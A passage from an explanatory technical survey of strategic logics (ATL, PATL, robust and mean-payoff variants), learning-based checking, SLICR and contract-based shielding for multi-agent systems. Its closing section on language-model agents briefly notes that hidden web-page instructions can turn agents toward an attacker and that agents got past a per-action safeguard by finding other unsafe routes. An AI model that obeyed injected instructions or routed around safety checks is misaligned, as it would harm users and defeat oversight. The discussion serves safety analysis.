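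They checked three formulas on three kinds of model, using time steps of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds. For the models with probabilities, the table shows which of the thresholds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 the rocket could guarantee.

| Condition | No probabilities | Probabilities, exact state known | Probabilities, rounded sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(good ∧ finish) | true | 0.25; also 0.5 with 1-second steps | 0.25 |
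| G(disengaged → good) | true | 0.25; also 0.5 with 1- and 0.2-second steps | 0.25 |
| G(finish → (good ∨ disengaged)) | true | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.25 and 0.5 |

The first row leaves out 0.1-second steps for the probabilistic models because those checks timed out after four hours, even though the models had only 11,210 states at that resolution.

In every completed check with probabilities, the rocket failed to guarantee a good finish with probability 0.9. The only condition it could guarantee at 0.9 allows it to come down off course as long as its engine is disengaged. The results also depend on the time step. When the rocket knew its exact state, G(disengaged → good) passed at probability 0.5 with steps of 1 and 0.2 seconds but failed with steps of 0.5 and 0.1 seconds.

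In the first column, which covers the model without probabilities, "true" probably means that the rocket succeeds if the weather is favorable. It can't be a worst-case guarantee for the same flights. If the model had treated the weather as an opponent, a true formula would hold on every run, so it would have probability 1 when probabilities were added to the same transitions. But two of the three formulas fail at 0.9 with probabilities added, even when the rocket knows its exact state.

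Counting transitions also has a weakness, because it assigns probability zero to any gust that never occurred in the data. This has the same effect as leaving a move out of an ATL model.

### Long-run averages and small breaches

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, from August 2026, expresses guarantees as long-run averages instead of probabilities. In its main example, two robots carry pallets from two loading bays, each supplying a different production line. They can deliver only if both choose the same bay and the aisle is clear. Other traffic can block the aisle, but not twice in a row. A delivery earns 4 points for the line that bay supplies, and a failed attempt takes 1 point from both lines.

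The robots can serve both lines forever and guarantee each an average of 1/3 of a point per step by alternating between the bays. If the aisle is blocked as often as possible, two deliveries take six steps, in which each line gains 4 points and loses 2. No strategy can guarantee both lines a higher average. The robots could earn one line a higher average by always serving its bay, but the other line would get nothing. The engineer therefore has to check the service requirement and the averages together.

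Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, deal with assumptions that sometimes fail. Suppose a power company has to keep the lights on as long as a certain line works. The obvious condition, G line → G lights, has a loophole: if the line fails even once, the assumption is false, and the company can leave everyone in the dark forever. Robust ATL replaces "true" and "false" with five grades for "always p":

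1. p always holds.
2. p holds at every step from some point on.
3. p holds infinitely often.
4. p holds at least once.
5. p never holds.

The implication is now fully true only if the goal's grade is at least as good as the assumption's. If the line fails only finitely often, the lights may fail too, but only finitely often. Checking still takes polynomial time, as it does for ATL.

These grades suit faults that a system can recover from. They are less suitable for permanent harm, because the goal "the robot never injures anyone" would get the second-best grade whether a run had a single fatal accident or a million accidents followed by an endless safe period.

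### Learning without a model

All these checks need a model, but for many systems nobody knows the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves, receives rewards and gradually improves its strategy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Alternating-Time Logic* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to check PATL formulas with a single coalition operator. It sets the rewards so that the best expected reward equals the highest probability of success the coalition can guarantee. The program estimates this probability by Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each move from experience, and compares the estimate with the threshold p.

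Hahn and colleagues also reduced the number of moves the program has to consider. Their example is the second round of Turkey's 2023 presidential election, in which about 64 million voters each had three choices but only two results were possible. The program can learn about the results instead of the 3^64,000,000 combinations of votes.

The method turns each round into a short game in which the coalition moves first and the others can see its move before they respond. At the crossing, this would make robot 1's chance of getting across safely 0, although the robot can bring that chance as close to 1 as it likes if it can hide its random choice. The answer is cautious, but it is an estimate from finite experience, not a proof.

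Formulas can also guide learning more directly. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues automatically generate reward machines from an abstract model of the environment and a team goal written in a fragment of ATL. These machines track the team's progress and give rewards to the learning agents.

### Training against a sample of opponents

The ship-and-pirate example comes from SLICR, the November 2026 system that trains agents on Strategy Logic formulas. Rafieioskouei and colleagues designed it for agents that see only part of the state and face many different opponents.

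A SLICR agent cannot read its opponents' strategies, so it has to infer them. One neural network, the encoder, compresses what the agent has seen and done into a list of numbers. During training, other networks use this list to reconstruct the opponents' observations and actions and to predict their next few actions, so that the encoder learns to keep information that reveals the opponents' behaviour. After training, the agent needs only the encoder and its own observations. The rewards come from a score for how well the run satisfies the formula.

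SLICR also has a "shield", a classifier that recognises opponents that move completely at random and excludes episodes against them from training, because those episodes could mislead the learner. The shield is not meant to prevent harm, does not block any of the agent's moves, and is switched off after training.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested SLICR on a predator-prey game, Google Research Football and combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. They compared an adaptive version, for the goal "every opponent strategy has a good reply", with a simpler version, for the goal "one strategy is good against every opponent". The table gives median results for football and StarCraft.

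| Task | Adaptive, familiar opponents | Adaptive, new opponents | Simpler, familiar opponents | Simpler, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, chased from behind (goals) | 47 | 37 | 12 | 14 |
| Football, two defenders ahead (goals) | 40 | 44 | 24 | 12 |
| StarCraft, three marines a side (wins) | 99% | 89% | 96% | 87% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of five (wins) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| StarCraft, three stalkers against three zealots (wins) | 100% | 86% | 98% | 87% |

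Adapting to the opponent clearly helped in football but made little difference in StarCraft. SLICR also beat LIAM, an earlier method that models opponents. LIAM rarely won against new opponents in the last scenario.

These are good results for learning, but they don't establish the formulas. The formulas require a successful reply to every opponent strategy, whereas SLICR maximises the probability of success against opponents that it samples uniformly from a set. In the ship-and-pirate example, a set of replies that beats only three of the four pirate strategies scores 0.75 but doesn't satisfy the formula. SLICR could likewise succeed 99% of the time and still always lose to one strategy, which a real adversary would look for. The tests with new opponents reduce this worry only a little, because those opponents also came from standard training methods or built-in game programs and were not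 searching for SLICR's weaknesses.

The two versions are also closer than their formulas suggest. The adaptive agent receives only its own history, never its opponent's strategy. Once training ends, its networks together form a single rule from histories to moves, which is a strategy. Each adaptive agent might therefore also satisfy the stronger claim that one strategy works against every opponent. An engineer could test that claim by freezing the agent and training new opponents to beat it. A successful opponent would refute the claim, but failing to find one would not prove it.

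### Shields that make every permitted run safe

In most work on safe learning, a shield is a filter that allows only safe moves. If the model is known, the loop for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe provides a shield that allows the coalition any move certain to keep the system inside the final set. The agents can then learn any behavior within these limits without breaking the guarantee.

With several agents, each needs its own filter, since they may not be able to communicate while acting. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. This is the situation in w if 1 means "go". If each robot's filter allowed only moves that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots would wait forever.

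Their solution is a contract that gives each agent an obligation on which the others can rely. At the crossing, robot 2 could have the obligation to wait until robot 1 is across:

| State | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may |
|---|---|---|
| w | go or wait | wait |
| d1 | – | go or wait |

Every combination of permitted moves is safe, and the robots can still learn to get across quickly. The obligation uses weak until, so robot 2 doesn't violate it if robot 1 never moves. But robot 2 must be able to see when robot 1 is across.

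The program builds such filters from contracts whose obligations together imply the safety goal. It combines each contract with a finite model of the environment and removes moves until every permitted joint move is safe and leads to a state where safe moves remain. During training, a learning algorithm chooses among the approved contracts by how much reward the team earns under each.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, had already used obligations of this kind for a line of cars. A car can avoid hitting the one in front but can't stop the one behind from hitting it, so they built each car's filter on the assumption that the car behind has a filter too. Building the filters one by one reduced the computation from hours to seconds. Their method requires ordering the agents so that each relies only on the guarantees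 of those before it, whereas Adalat and colleagues check the whole contract at once, so agents can rely on each other.

Unlike SLICR's success rates, a contract shield's guarantee covers every run, including those during training. At the crossing, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬crash becomes true once both filters are in place. But the guarantee requires every agent to have its filter. If a stranger's robot arrives at the crossing without a filter, robot 1's permission to go in w is no longer safe.

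### What is missing for language-model agents

Contract shields also need a finite model of everything that affects safety, which is hard to provide for a group of language-model agents. A robot in w has two moves, but there is no complete list of moves for an agent that can write and run code. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note that language models generate plans at random and that these plans may be open-ended. A designer can make the list finite by allowing only certain tool calls, such as "refund an order of up to $50", but software outside the language model then has to enforce the restriction.

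The states are just as hard to model. In a concurrent game structure, the current state and the agents' moves determine what can happen next, so the state for a language-model agent would have to include the conversation so far, the files it can change and the websites it can reach. An engineer could track only a few facts, such as who holds which password, but the game structure would then have to include every way those facts can change. Estimating probabilities from past behaviour, as in the rocket study, is also risky, because a new prompt or a new version of the language model may change those probabilities.

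It can be unclear what counts as one agent. A concurrent game structure has a fixed set of agents, but an agent may hand part of its task to another or start a copy of itself. Instructions hidden in a web page may also lead an agent to work for an attacker. If ten agents are copies of the same language model, the same hidden instructions could affect all ten, so a proof that no single one can force harm gives little assurance. A cautious engineer would put all the copies in one coalition when checking for threats.

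Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to delegate tasks and negotiate, specifies how messages travel but doesn't ensure that the outcome is fair or efficient. They also ran an auction in which bidding one's true valuation is provably the best strategy. One language model did so in all 30 trials, and another in only 3.3% of them. Guarantees that assume rational opponents may therefore fail with such agents. An ATL guarantee avoids this problem because it holds whatever the opponents do, but it still requires a list of their possible actions.

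Most existing safeguards for these agents work without a full model and check one action at a time. In one surveyed study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. The survey found no method that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements while leaving the agents useful. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, and each of those seven rests on only one or two studies.

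In another study, of agents that use tools to carry out transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Checking single actions isn't enough, because a filter that looks one step ahead blocks only the moves that lead straight to harm. The loop for G also removes earlier moves that lead to states where harm has become unavoidable, but this requires a model of the states and moves.
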